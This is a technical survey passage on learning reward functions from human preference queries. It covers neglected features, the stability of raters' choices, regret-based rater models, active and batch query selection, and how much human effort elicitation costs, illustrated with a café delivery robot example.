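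The assumption that unmentioned features don't matter can fail. The café owner may say only "it kept its distance" and leave out time because the two runs hardly differed in it, even though she cares about it. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only the feature's values in the pair she saw, instead of treating the feature as irrelevant everywhere. Swapping two nearly equal times changes almost nothing, so it does little harm.

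In a flight-booking task, researchers used the language model GPT-4 to match people's descriptions to a list of eight features. The learner did better with these descriptions than with ordinary comparisons, even though the descriptions were messy. But a complaint about something not on the list would have matched no feature. If the café owner writes that the robot rattles, the comment helps only if the engineer reads it and adds a measurement of noise.

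Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note in *Asking Smarter Questions* that new features can also come from training on human input, or from a language model that reads a description of the task. Training on human input takes more of people's time. A language model supplies the names of features but not their measurements, so a robot without a microphone can't use the suggestion "noise". A long list of suggestions will also contain features that don't matter, and each one adds a weight to estimate.

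### Queries about what the teacher neglected

Merker and colleagues consider a learner that has a person's demonstrations and a list of all the relevant features, along with some irrelevant ones. The person can't attend to everything at once. While steering a robot that is carrying a cup of coffee, she may keep it away from the laptop but forget about the people nearby. The learner then wrongly takes her carelessness as evidence that she doesn't mind the robot passing close to them.

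Their method divides the features into three groups: those it learned well from the demonstrations, those that matter but the teacher neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. An earlier method identifies the neglected features by how much they vary in the demonstrations. A program finds the irrelevant ones by asking a language model about each feature ten times and taking the majority answer.

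The program summarises the posterior from the demonstrations as a normal distribution, and then changes it group by group. Suppose the café owner has steered the delivery robot, and the learner has these estimates, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Feature | Group | After demonstrations | Prior for the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Well taught | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from pedestrians | Neglected | −0.1 ± 0.1 | Flat |
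| Parked bicycles passed | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The flat prior removes the misleading evidence about distance, so the queries don't first have to overcome it. The last prior depends on how consistent the language model's answers are. If it answers that bicycles are irrelevant eight times out of ten, the program sets the precision (1 divided by the variance) to 0.8 times the typical precision of the well-taught features. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about distance, so the pairs of runs with the highest information gain are those that differ in distance.

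The program can also show the rater which feature it is uncertain about and prompt her to focus on it. It gives each feature its own β and sets every β except that feature's to zero, so it interprets her answer as if she had ignored the other features.

### Results in simulation and with people

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm that carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones. They measured the true reward of each learner's 20 highest-ranked trajectories. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new prior beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the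 distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero improved less, so discarding the bad evidence about neglected features accounted for much of the improvement. If the program wrongly put a well-taught feature in the neglected group, it discarded good evidence and had to learn that feature's weight again from the queries.

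In the user study, twelve people each tried the old and new priors, both with and without the explanation, and answered ten queries for each of two coffee tasks. Both the new prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward (p < .001 for each), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found queries with an explanation easier to answer and understood their purpose better, but did not significantly prefer them overall.

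However, the experimenters gave participants the four objectives, simulated the careless demonstrations, and used the correct grouping of features. The study therefore shows that people can answer focused questions well, but it doesn't test the whole method with a real teacher's mistakes.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of explained queries with that of demonstrating a task by physically guiding the robot, using data from 12 different people in an earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand was 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = .002). Overall workload was 17.4 for queries and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not significant. Excluding physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Queries spared people from moving a heavy arm, but the study found no clear reduction in mental effort.

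### What focused questions leave out

The method doesn't revise the grouping it is given as answers arrive. It also can't discover a feature missing from the list, so leaving out noise would still bias the café owner's weights. Even a listed feature may measure the wrong thing. In a demonstration with a real robot arm and a knife, the program measured the gripper's distance from the centre of the stove, so the gripper could pass close to the edge and still score well.

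The explanation can also distort the learned weights. If the café owner attends only to distance, her answers show that she wants more of it, but not how much speed she would give up for it. In the simulations with one neglected feature, learners that used explanations did best after a few queries and then got worse. The weight on the neglected feature kept growing, and because the method limits the length of w to 1, the other weights had to shrink. For example, if the distance weight grows from 0.6 to 0.9, the largest possible speed weight falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

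There was still a benefit after ten queries in the user study, despite the decline. Real people may gain more from a narrow question than simulated raters, who can weigh every feature at once without effort. But some participants noticed the missing trade-off. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the neglected features become clearer. They have not tested when to do this, or whether changing the instruction partway through would make the queries harder to answer.

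## Do people answer as the model assumes?

The learner assumes that the café owner's weights stay the same across all queries and that her mistakes are independent of each other. If so, when the engineer shows her the same pair of runs on ten different days, she is equally likely to pick the better run each day. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her answer should change often only when the two runs are about equally good.

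### The same pair on ten days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, also repeated questions, about who should receive a donated kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers (19 and 52 people). Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose who should get the only kidney. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

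Three of the repeated pairs in each study were easy, and on average participants gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. This is one of the hard pairs from the larger study:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
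| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose patient A 53% of the time. On average, each of them departed from their own more frequent answer 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of change for controversial pairs at about 10–18%, although the averages for the four pairs that really divided people range from 10% to 14%. Individuals differed widely, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

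Two answers conflict more often than these percentages imply. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair 86% of the time, two of her answers to that pair will differ 24% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin for each of 20 presentations would score about 59% on this measure, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the hard pairs in the larger study, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice. For the pair above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. A window also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so slips of the mouse were probably rare. The number of differences between the patients didn't matter much either, since one easy pair differed in all five features and still had 99% stability.

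The best predictor of whether a participant's answer changed was the difference in utility between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues calculated this difference for each repeated pair by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers. On the hard pairs, a larger difference went with more stable answers (r = 0.43). This is roughly what the model predicts. With β = 1, an 86% chance of the usual answer corresponds to a utility advantage of 1.8, and answers to easy pairs should hardly ever change. The changed answers alone therefore don't show that anyone's weights changed.

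### Did the weights move?

To find out, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and measured how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients:

| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| A fixed rule applied without error, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

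They conclude that participants may have changed how they decided from one session to the next, and find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with each other. Both comparisons have a weakness. The fixed rule never makes a mistake, so a participant with constant weights and ordinary Bradley–Terry errors would also fall short of it. The models compared across participants used all of each person's sessions, while those compared within one participant used about 60 answers each and were therefore less accurate. With equal data, the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others would probably be wider.

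In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and better test. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions on kidney allocation, now with eight features, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, again mostly on close calls. This time the researchers measured closeness only from answers to other pairs, so changes of mind on the repeated pairs couldn't affect it.

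Agreement between two sessions' models also fell as the time between the sessions grew. If people's weights were fixed and their errors independent, sessions two days apart would agree no better than sessions ten days apart. However, the correlation was small (−0.12), and some of it could have arisen because people were less attentive in later sessions.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both than for the 147 who were stable on both. Some of that difference follows from how the researchers formed the groups, since erratic answers are bound to be hard to predict. It is more telling that, for three of the four sessions used for training, a model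 trained on an unstable person's answers from that session became less accurate as more queries passed.

Among people with stable answers, the fitted models came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, which would make their early answers more reliable. Or they may have worked out what they thought as they went along, in which case the later answers are better. An engineer can't determine from the recorded choices which explanation is right.

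### Preferences that form during the interview

The second explanation, long argued in psychology, is that people facing an unfamiliar choice have no stored ranking to consult, so they construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. That preference may become more stable with practice. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* cites several studies in support, including a 1999 study by Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely, and argues that moral judgements can form in the same way.

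The café owner has probably never asked herself how many seconds of delay would make up for a second of closeness. If her first query shows a robot brushing past a child, she may decide that distance comes first and apply this rule to every later pair. She might adopt a different rule if the first query shows a cold lunch and an angry customer. The engineer's calculation treats each answer as evidence about weights that already existed, and it gives the same result whatever the order of the answers. But if she constructs her preferences as she answers, the order of the queries can change the weights, and an active learner that chooses the queries also influences the weights it estimates.

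Repeating questions is a poor test of this argument, because someone who invents a rule on the first day and sticks to it will give more consistent answers than someone who has firm preferences but makes many errors. A better test is to randomly assign people different instructions or questions and check whether their answers differ. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite work which found that people often adjust their answers when they believe the answers will train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They take this as a reason to treat preference data as survey measurements, which depend on the wording and setting of the question.

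One reply is that the weights need not have existed beforehand, as long as they predict what the owner will choose later, and a noisy summary can do that. The models that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to individual participants averaged 91% accuracy in the smaller study and 89% in the larger. But most of their pairs combined random features, so many of the choices would have been easy. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair 86% of the time and departs from it at random, no model can correctly predict her next answer to that pair more than 86% of the time.

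How much this instability matters depends on the decision. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that 80–90% stability may be good enough for choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but that nobody should base a kidney policy on questions that participants answered only once. They add that a participant's answers may be unstable because she is indifferent between two patients. She could then alternate between them while following a consistent rule, though the choice would still matter to the patients.

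### What a rater judges in a clip

A rater can also be perfectly stable and still answer a different question from the one the learner assumes. Christiano and colleagues, like most later researchers, assumed that raters compare the total reward collected during each clip, which is called the partial return. If R(A) is the partial return of clip A and β is 1,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

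Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The difference between them is what the action wastes. A clip's regret is the total waste over its steps, and the rater tends to prefer the clip with less of it:

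regret(A) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))).

When actions have predictable results, regret equals V* at the start of the clip, minus the partial return, minus V* at the end. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, every move costs 1, and the robot is five moves from the customer. The engineer shows the owner two clips that each last two moves:

| Clip | Partial return | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
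|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the customer | −2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Two moves away from the customer | −2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that she will choose the clip of the robot approaching the customer 98% of the time, which seems much more likely. Knox and colleagues give a starker example, in which one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it still adds regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

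### What the regret model can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that if raters answer according to regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips determine which policies are optimal. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips at the top of the ranking show every optimal action. The result holds even if raters make random mistakes and the engineer doesn't know the discount factor.

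Partial return offers no such guarantee, because error-free comparisons of outcomes reveal only their order. Suppose the choice is between a safe 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with equal chance. A rater who judged the decision would prefer both the winning and the losing clip to the safe one, but if the win paid only 9, they would prefer the safe clip to both. A rater who compared outcomes would rank the win first, the safe clip second and the loss last in either case. The constant bonus for each second cancels under partial return, but it changes a clip's regret if it changes which actions are optimal.

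These theorems assume that the rater knows the best course of action from every state, which would be difficult for a café owner watching a two-second clip. The learner must also re-estimate V* for every reward function it considers, so Knox and colleagues approximated V* using a set of policies computed in advance.

Suppose the owner judges by regret, but the learner wrongly assumes she judges by partial return. When results are predictable, the learner can fit her answers perfectly by giving each move its true reward plus V* at the next state minus V* at the current one. This is potential shaping with V* as the potential, so apart from the undetermined constant, the mistake doesn't change the best policy as long as the streets stay the same. But V* depends on the old streets, so the learned reward could lead the robot to a worse policy after roadworks.

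### Evidence from human raters

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple delivery game on a grid. The van earned $50 at its destination, lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and paid $1 or $2 for most moves, depending on the road surface. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people actually gave:

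| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric average. The regret model fits better, but neither model explains most of the variation in people's answers. A separate test supports the idea behind the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

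With fewer than about 100 answers, the regret model also led to good policies more often than the partial-return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced nearly optimal policies. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data solely to help the partial-return model, which had previously done worse than driving at random, so the comparison favored that model. However, all the human answers came from one map and concerned an assigned goal.

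In their follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people could learn to answer as a model assumes. They showed some participants the partial return or the regret of each clip, without saying how to use it. In both cases, the answers moved significantly towards the corresponding model. A real engineer can't display these numbers, because they depend on the reward function he is trying to learn, so the researchers also trained people to work out one of the two quantities for themselves. This also brought the answers closer to the corresponding model, with ten participants in each group.

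Training had less consistent effects on the learned reward functions. Answers from people trained in regret produced better reward functions than answers from untrained people. Training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, even though participants followed that model more closely. When participants learned a method in the delivery game and then rated clips from a different game, those taught partial return still used it, but those taught regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a new game exhausted the regret group. Changing only the wording of the question helped for some models in some settings.

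How someone judges a clip therefore depends partly on their training and the interface. This gives some support to the idea that preferences are constructed, although the researchers assigned participants a reward function and changed only how participants applied it. The choice between partial return and regret matters less when each option is a single decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this is usually the case when language models are trained on comparisons.

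### Active selection when preferences change

An active learner chooses each question based on the owner's earlier answers, so misleading answers can do more damage. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tested this with 50 simulated agents in each setting, 3 to 15 features and 5 to 50 comparisons. Each feature took a value from 1 to 10, and in most tests utility was a weighted sum of the features, with random weights between −1 and 1. The learner also fitted a weighted sum. The researchers then measured how many of 1,000 new comparisons it predicted correctly.

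They compared random queries with two active rules, which each chose from 1,000 random pairs. The boundary rule picked the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate, and the Bayesian rule picked the pair with the highest information gain. When the agents had fixed linear preferences and made no mistakes, both active rules beat random queries in every case.

In the next tests, each agent changed its weights once, after a set number of comparisons such as 10, 20 or 30. Some agents dropped every feature except their most important one or one chosen at random, some went from one feature to all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. Both active rules did better than random queries until the change. With five features and an early change, the Bayesian rule soon recovered. For example, when agents kept only their most important feature after 10 comparisons, it did better than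 random queries again within another 10. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active rules often did no better than random queries for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse. Recovery was hardest after a switch to entirely new weights, but both rules recovered well when agents kept their four most important features.

The café example with three candidate weights shows why. Suppose the owner's weights are (0.8, 0.2), and she chooses the fast run A over the slow run B four times. Her weights then change to (0.2, 0.8), and she chooses B every time. The new weights become the most probable only after twelve such answers. From the second answer to the eleventh, the learner's best guess is that she cares equally about speed and distance, which has never been true.

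Old answers cause the same problem for a learner that asks random questions, but an active learner also uses them to choose what to ask. After the four choices of A, the active learner predicts the next answer so confidently that the information gain of A versus B has fallen from 0.39 bits to 0.06. It therefore gives low priority to this query, even though the answer would reveal the change. A learner that picks queries at random would ask it as often as before.

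### When the form of utility is wrong

The researchers also gave some agents preferences that no weighted sum could represent. Some of these agents used shallow decision trees. An owner might choose this way if she wanted lunch within ten minutes but didn't care how much earlier it came. Both active rules did about as well as random queries or worse when there were few features, but the Bayesian rule was slightly ahead after 30 comparisons when there were many.

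For other agents, the importance of one feature depended on another, as when an owner minds close passes more if the robot is moving fast. Both active rules could still beat random queries when there were few such interactions relative to the number of features, but accuracy fell as the interactions increased. As with missing features, the advantage of active selection shrank as the learner's model became less accurate, probably because questions chosen to separate the candidates may not reveal an error they all share.

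### Two kinds of noise

Finally, the researchers added random variation in two different places. With response noise, the agent calculates the utility difference correctly and then adds a random error with standard deviation σ. With preference noise, the agent draws new weights for every query from a normal distribution around its average weights w*, with variance σ²/d for each of the d weights. If Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and |ψ| is the length of the vector of feature differences, the chance of choosing A is

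- response noise: Φ( w·ψ / σ )
- preference noise: Φ( √d w*·ψ / (σ|ψ|) ).

With response noise, the Bayesian rule did better than random queries even at high σ. At σ = 2, it did so after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary rule lost its advantage as σ increased because it selects comparisons between options of similar utility, which response noise affects most. With preference noise, neither active rule did much better than random queries at almost any noise level.

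The formulas suggest a reason. Doubling every feature difference makes the choice easier under response noise, so a learner can make the same trade-off clearer to the rater by showing her more extreme options. Under preference noise, doubling ψ also doubles |ψ|, so the probability stays the same and more extreme options don't make the question clearer.

The comparison between response noise and preference noise is also uneven, because σ means something different for each. By a rough calculation for random pairs with ten features, σ = 2 reverses about 8% of answers under response noise and about 26% under preference noise. The results may therefore differ because of the amount of noise as well as its source.

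Real raters probably have both kinds of variation. Either would make close calls unstable, so the kidney studies can't separate them. An engineer could try to separate them by showing the owner the same trade-off at two sizes, such as (2, 0) against (0, 2) and (8, 0) against (0, 8). If she is no more consistent on the larger pair, the variation is probably in her weights.

None of the kidney studies compared active with random queries. Active selection beat random selection in Bıyık's mini-golf study, but 15 queries per method left little time for people's preferences to change. The simulations therefore show which failures are possible, but not how often they happen with human raters.

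To remedy some of these failures, the researchers suggest ignoring the first few answers or counting older answers less. If the engineer counted each of the owner's four early choices as half an answer, the learner would need six answers instead of twelve to find her new weights. But if her weights had not changed, he would lose half of that evidence, and if her later answers differed only because she was tired, he would be discounting the wrong ones.

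## How much human effort does elicitation cost?

An answer of "A" or "B" carries at most one bit, so it can at best halve the number of possibilities. This gives the engineer a rough idea of how many questions the café owner will have to answer. Only the direction of w affects how she ranks the runs, and with d features, it takes d − 1 numbers to describe a direction. To know each of these to within a fraction ε of its range, he has to distinguish about (1/ε)^(d − 1) possibilities, which takes at least

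(d − 1) log₂(1/ε)

answers. With five weights and ε = 0.05, this is 4 × 4.32, or about 18 answers. If each answer carries only 0.39 bits, as the first comparison of A and B did, the number rises to about 45.

This bound is rough because it ignores the shape of the weight space and assumes that some pair of runs always splits the remaining possibilities evenly. It also underestimates how many answers are needed from raters who make mistakes, because their later answers carry less and less information. For large samples under the Bradley–Terry model, halving the error takes four times as many answers, so the engineer would need about 180 answers in total to reduce the error from 0.05 to 0.025. The bound gives only about 55, because it counts the halving as another four bits, or about ten more answers.

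### What studies have asked of people

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked ten people to compare simulated driving and throwing. Here are their numbers beside those of some earlier studies, all with human raters and linear utilities:

| Task | Features | Bound at one bit per answer | Answers per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes (Tung and colleagues) | 5 | 18 | 6 | 25 |
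| Driving (Bıyık and colleagues) | 4 | 13 | 15 for each selection rule | 15 |
| Driving (Bıyık and Sadigh) | 4 | 13 | 150 | 10 |
| Throwing (Bıyık and Sadigh) | 4 | 13 | 150 | 10 |
| Kidney allocation (Boerstler and colleagues) | 5 | 18 | 300 or more | 52 |

The experimenters usually fixed the number of questions in advance, so most of these figures show how many questions people were willing to answer rather than how many the learner needed. Six answers about delivery routes can carry at most six bits, enough to find each of four numbers to within about a third of its range. It is therefore unsurprising that the median correlation with the target was only 0.78.

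Bıyık and Sadigh also found that about 70 answers were enough to learn safe and sensible driving, and about 100 to learn reasonable throwing. These counts are five to eight times the bound, or two to three times the bound at 0.39 bits per answer. They are approximate, because Bıyık and Sadigh judged the behaviour by eye and without a comparison group. Some participants didn't know how to compare throws that landed between the two baskets, and their weights remained less certain even after 150 answers.

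The bound is little help with neural reward functions. For the network with 5,377 parameters described earlier, it would be about 23,000 answers. But Christiano and colleagues used between 700 and 5,500 human answers in their main experiments, and Lee and colleagues taught an agent to do a backflip with 50. Many parameter settings produce nearly the same rewards, so the learner doesn't have to tell them all apart.

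The number of answers also doesn't show how long they take. In the larger kidney study, people took about 9 to 14 seconds to compare one hard pair of written profiles. The café owner would need nine minutes to watch runs A and B at normal speed, so 45 such questions would take her almost seven hours. If the engineer plays the recordings 20 times faster, the owner can watch both in 27 seconds. But the 5 seconds of run B spent close to people would then last a quarter of a second, and she might miss them.

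### Waiting for the next question

After every answer, an active learner has to update its estimate and search for a new query while the rater waits. When Bıyık and colleagues had people train a real robot arm, each query took about 45 seconds to generate. Participants waited about 11 minutes in total for fifteen queries, and several complained. The wait may be one reason they didn't rate the system as easier to use than one based only on demonstrations, even though many of them struggled to steer the arm.

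The program can reduce the waiting by choosing several questions at once. But if it takes the ten with the highest scores, many of them will be nearly the same. The engineer would learn a lot about speed and distance from ten versions of A versus B, but nothing about anything else.

Bıyık and Sadigh compared several ways to make a batch more varied. The best, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions. It finds the two that are most alike, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

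*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* adds a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour varied sets. In its simplest form, the score for a pair of questions with information gains g₁ and g₂ is

g₁² g₂² (1 − s²),

where s measures how similar their feature differences are, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the batch already contains A versus B, at 0.39 bits. A near copy with 0.38 bits and a similarity of 0.95 would add less to the batch than a different question with 0.25 bits and a similarity of 0.2, whose score is about four times as high. The program builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the score of the whole set most. In simulations with raters who made no mistakes, this method learned faster than the other batch methods in four of five tasks, and successive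 elimination won in the fifth.

These are the average times needed to generate a query, with batches of ten:

| Study | One query at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and Sadigh | 79–189 seconds | 4–6 seconds |
| *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* | 36–146 seconds | About 3 seconds |

In the later study's driving task, computing 70 questions one at a time would take 42 minutes, while computing them in batches would take less than four.

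However, the two columns also differ in where the questions came from. The one-at-a-time method designed new trajectories for every question, while the batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance. Both papers acknowledge this and argue that batches would still be faster, since they need fewer rounds of sampling and searching. But in their later user studies, Bıyık and colleagues chose questions one at a time from a pool of the same size, so an engineer could probably get some of the speed without batches.

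The disadvantage of a batch is that the program chooses all ten questions before seeing any of the answers. Bıyık and Sadigh measured the effect in a linear test system with a simulated rater that made mistakes. Choosing questions one at a time needed the fewest answers, random questions needed the most, and all the batch methods fell in between. In two other tasks, the one-at-a-time method did badly, probably because its search for new trajectories got stuck, so those results don't show how many extra answers batching requires.

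The theoretical guarantee is much weaker for batches. As described earlier, 30 greedy queries remove at least 95% of the volume that the best strategy could remove in 10. With batches of ten, the same guarantee requires 300 queries. The proof counts only one of the ten questions in each batch, so the real loss from batching should be far smaller.

Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger, because early answers change the estimate most. Batches also let several people answer at the same time, which saves everyone time if they share the same preferences. If they don't, pooling their answers causes the problems described earlier.

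### Starting with a demonstration or an instruction

A demonstration can carry far more than one bit of information, because the person chooses among a vast number of possible trajectories. In the simulations described earlier, one demonstration and ten queries did as well as 20 to 35 queries alone, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 queries.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the demonstration should come first because it helps the program choose better questions, though the proof of their theorem doesn't fully cover a series of greedily chosen questions. They also tested the order in four simulated tasks, each with one demonstration, 15 questions and 100 random reward functions. Giving the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving it out did much more harm than giving it last, especially in the first few questions. A person steering by hand would rarely do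 as well as these demonstrations, each of which was the best of all the trajectories in the pool of 500,000 queries.

In the study with the real arm, each participant trained the arm both ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 answers. The experimenters chose these numbers because they served a simulated user about equally well, which makes one extra demonstration worth roughly four answers. With real people, the robot trained only on demonstrations did much worse, and in many cases didn't reach for the target. The learner had put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, which was closer to the robot in one of the tests than it had been in training. For people who find a robot hard to steer, a demonstration may therefore be worth fewer than four answers. Merker and colleagues also found that guiding an arm by hand was far more physically demanding than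 answering queries.

*MAPLE* (2024) instead starts with an instruction in ordinary language. A language model receives a description of the task, a list of concepts that the program can measure, the person's instruction, and examples of other instructions with suitable weights. It outputs a weight for each concept, and the program uses these outputs as its first samples of w. The program then reduces its uncertainty about w by collecting feedback, including on how difficult the queries are.

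The counting bound can be used to estimate roughly how many answers an instruction could replace. Suppose the owner writes that the robot should keep away from people even if lunch is a little late. If this halves the plausible range of each of the four numbers that describe the direction of five weights, it provides four bits, the same as about ten answers at 0.39 bits each. But this depends on the language model interpreting "a little late" as she meant it. If it doesn't, her first answers will have to correct the starting weights, as they would after a poor demonstration.

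She could also use words later on, to explain her choices, which added no significant time in the small study by Peng and colleagues.

### More than A or B

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to get more information from each answer. An "About Equal" button allows three possible answers, so each answer can carry up to 1.58 bits. The gain in practice is smaller. In the three-candidate example, adding the button with δ = 1 raises the information from comparing A with B from 0.39 to 0.49 bits. If every answer carried that much, the estimate for five weights would fall from 45 answers to 35.

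The "About Equal" button helps both by avoiding forced guesses and by providing information about the weights. To separate these effects, Bıyık and colleagues ran simulations in which the learner ignored "About Equal" answers. It learned more slowly in three of the four tasks, so the answers were informative. The button still helped when the program had to estimate δ for each simulated rater. However, their studies with people used only two-way choices, so they don't show how often people would press the button to avoid thinking about a hard question.

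The engineer could also show the owner more than two runs. If she picks the best of K, her answer carries at most log₂ K bits, but she has to watch K runs:

| Format | Runs to watch | Maximum bits | Maximum bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best of three | 3 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Rank four | 4 | 4.58 | 1.15 |

Picking the best of three or four runs therefore saves almost no time if she spends most of it watching. Ranking four runs is more promising because she watches each run once and compares it with all the others, though she has to remember all four.

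Adding options can even reduce the information in an answer. Suppose the engineer adds a compromise, (2, 2), to the fast run (4, 0) and the slow run (0, 4). With the same three candidate weights, the answer carries 0.32 bits instead of 0.39, because an owner who cares mostly about speed will sometimes choose the compromise by mistake. Bıyık and colleagues' choice model allows any number of options, but they used pairs in all their experiments, so the possible savings in this table are calculated, not measured.

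Raters can also say how strongly they prefer an option. *ResponseRank* used answers from 227 crowdworkers who compared texts and marked each preference as slight or clear. These labels raised a reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Self-reported strength is noisy, and the method could only use it to rank a worker's clear preferences above the same worker's slight ones.

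### How long the rater takes

The time a rater takes to answer may reveal how strong her preference is without any extra effort from her. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for the two options builds up at random until it reaches a threshold. Let u be the utility of A minus the utility of B, and a the threshold, which is higher for a more cautious person. Then

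P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) tanh(au).

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. In the second, the average time is a² when the options are equally good and falls as the difference between them grows.

This is most useful when the choice is easy. Suppose a = 1. When u is 3, the rater chooses the worse option about once in 400 times, and when u is 6, about once in 160,000 times. With choices alone, the engineer would need thousands of answers to tell these two values of u apart. But the rater's average decision time falls from 0.33 to 0.17 seconds, a difference that a few dozen answers could reveal. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, dividing the rater's average choice by her average decision time gives u/a, so the learner can find the weights by ordinary linear regression.

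Li and colleagues tested this on three sets of recorded human choices. In one, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. In another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a reference snack. The fitted averages imply that choosing between equally liked options took about 2.8 seconds in the first dataset and 1.6 in the second, including the time needed to take in the question. The researchers then used the fitted models to simulate new answers, and gave each learner a fixed number of seconds to find the person's favourite option.

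Learners that used response times made fewer mistakes than those that used only choices. A rule for choosing questions that favoured close comparisons, where choices alone are most informative, did worse than one that ignored closeness. This was partly because people take longer over close comparisons and partly because the learner has to guess which comparisons are close. An active learner that needs fewer answers can therefore still waste time if its questions are slow to answer.

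All these tests used simulated answers that followed the model exactly. Li and colleagues warn that real response times may be unreliable when people work online and get distracted. If the café owner stops to serve a customer, the program will treat the delay as a sign that she found the choice difficult.

*ResponseRank* relies on a weaker assumption. It sorts each person's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the utility function to assign larger differences to the faster ones. It never compares one person's times with another's, so a slow reader doesn't appear to be indifferent about everything. With simulated response times, the method matched the standard Bradley–Terry method using 61–83% of the data.

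Response times did not help with the real crowdworkers. The workers had also rated several qualities of each text and justified their choices, so their response times may have reflected this extra work more than the strength of their preferences. Using agreement between workers was more effective, matching the standard method's benchmark score with about 30% fewer pairs. But four people had judged every pair, so this saves effort only if the engineer needed several opinions anyway.

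### When to stop asking

The later answers usually carry less information, and at some point they are no longer worth the owner's time. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost c(Q) and choose the one that maximises

I(Q) − c(Q).

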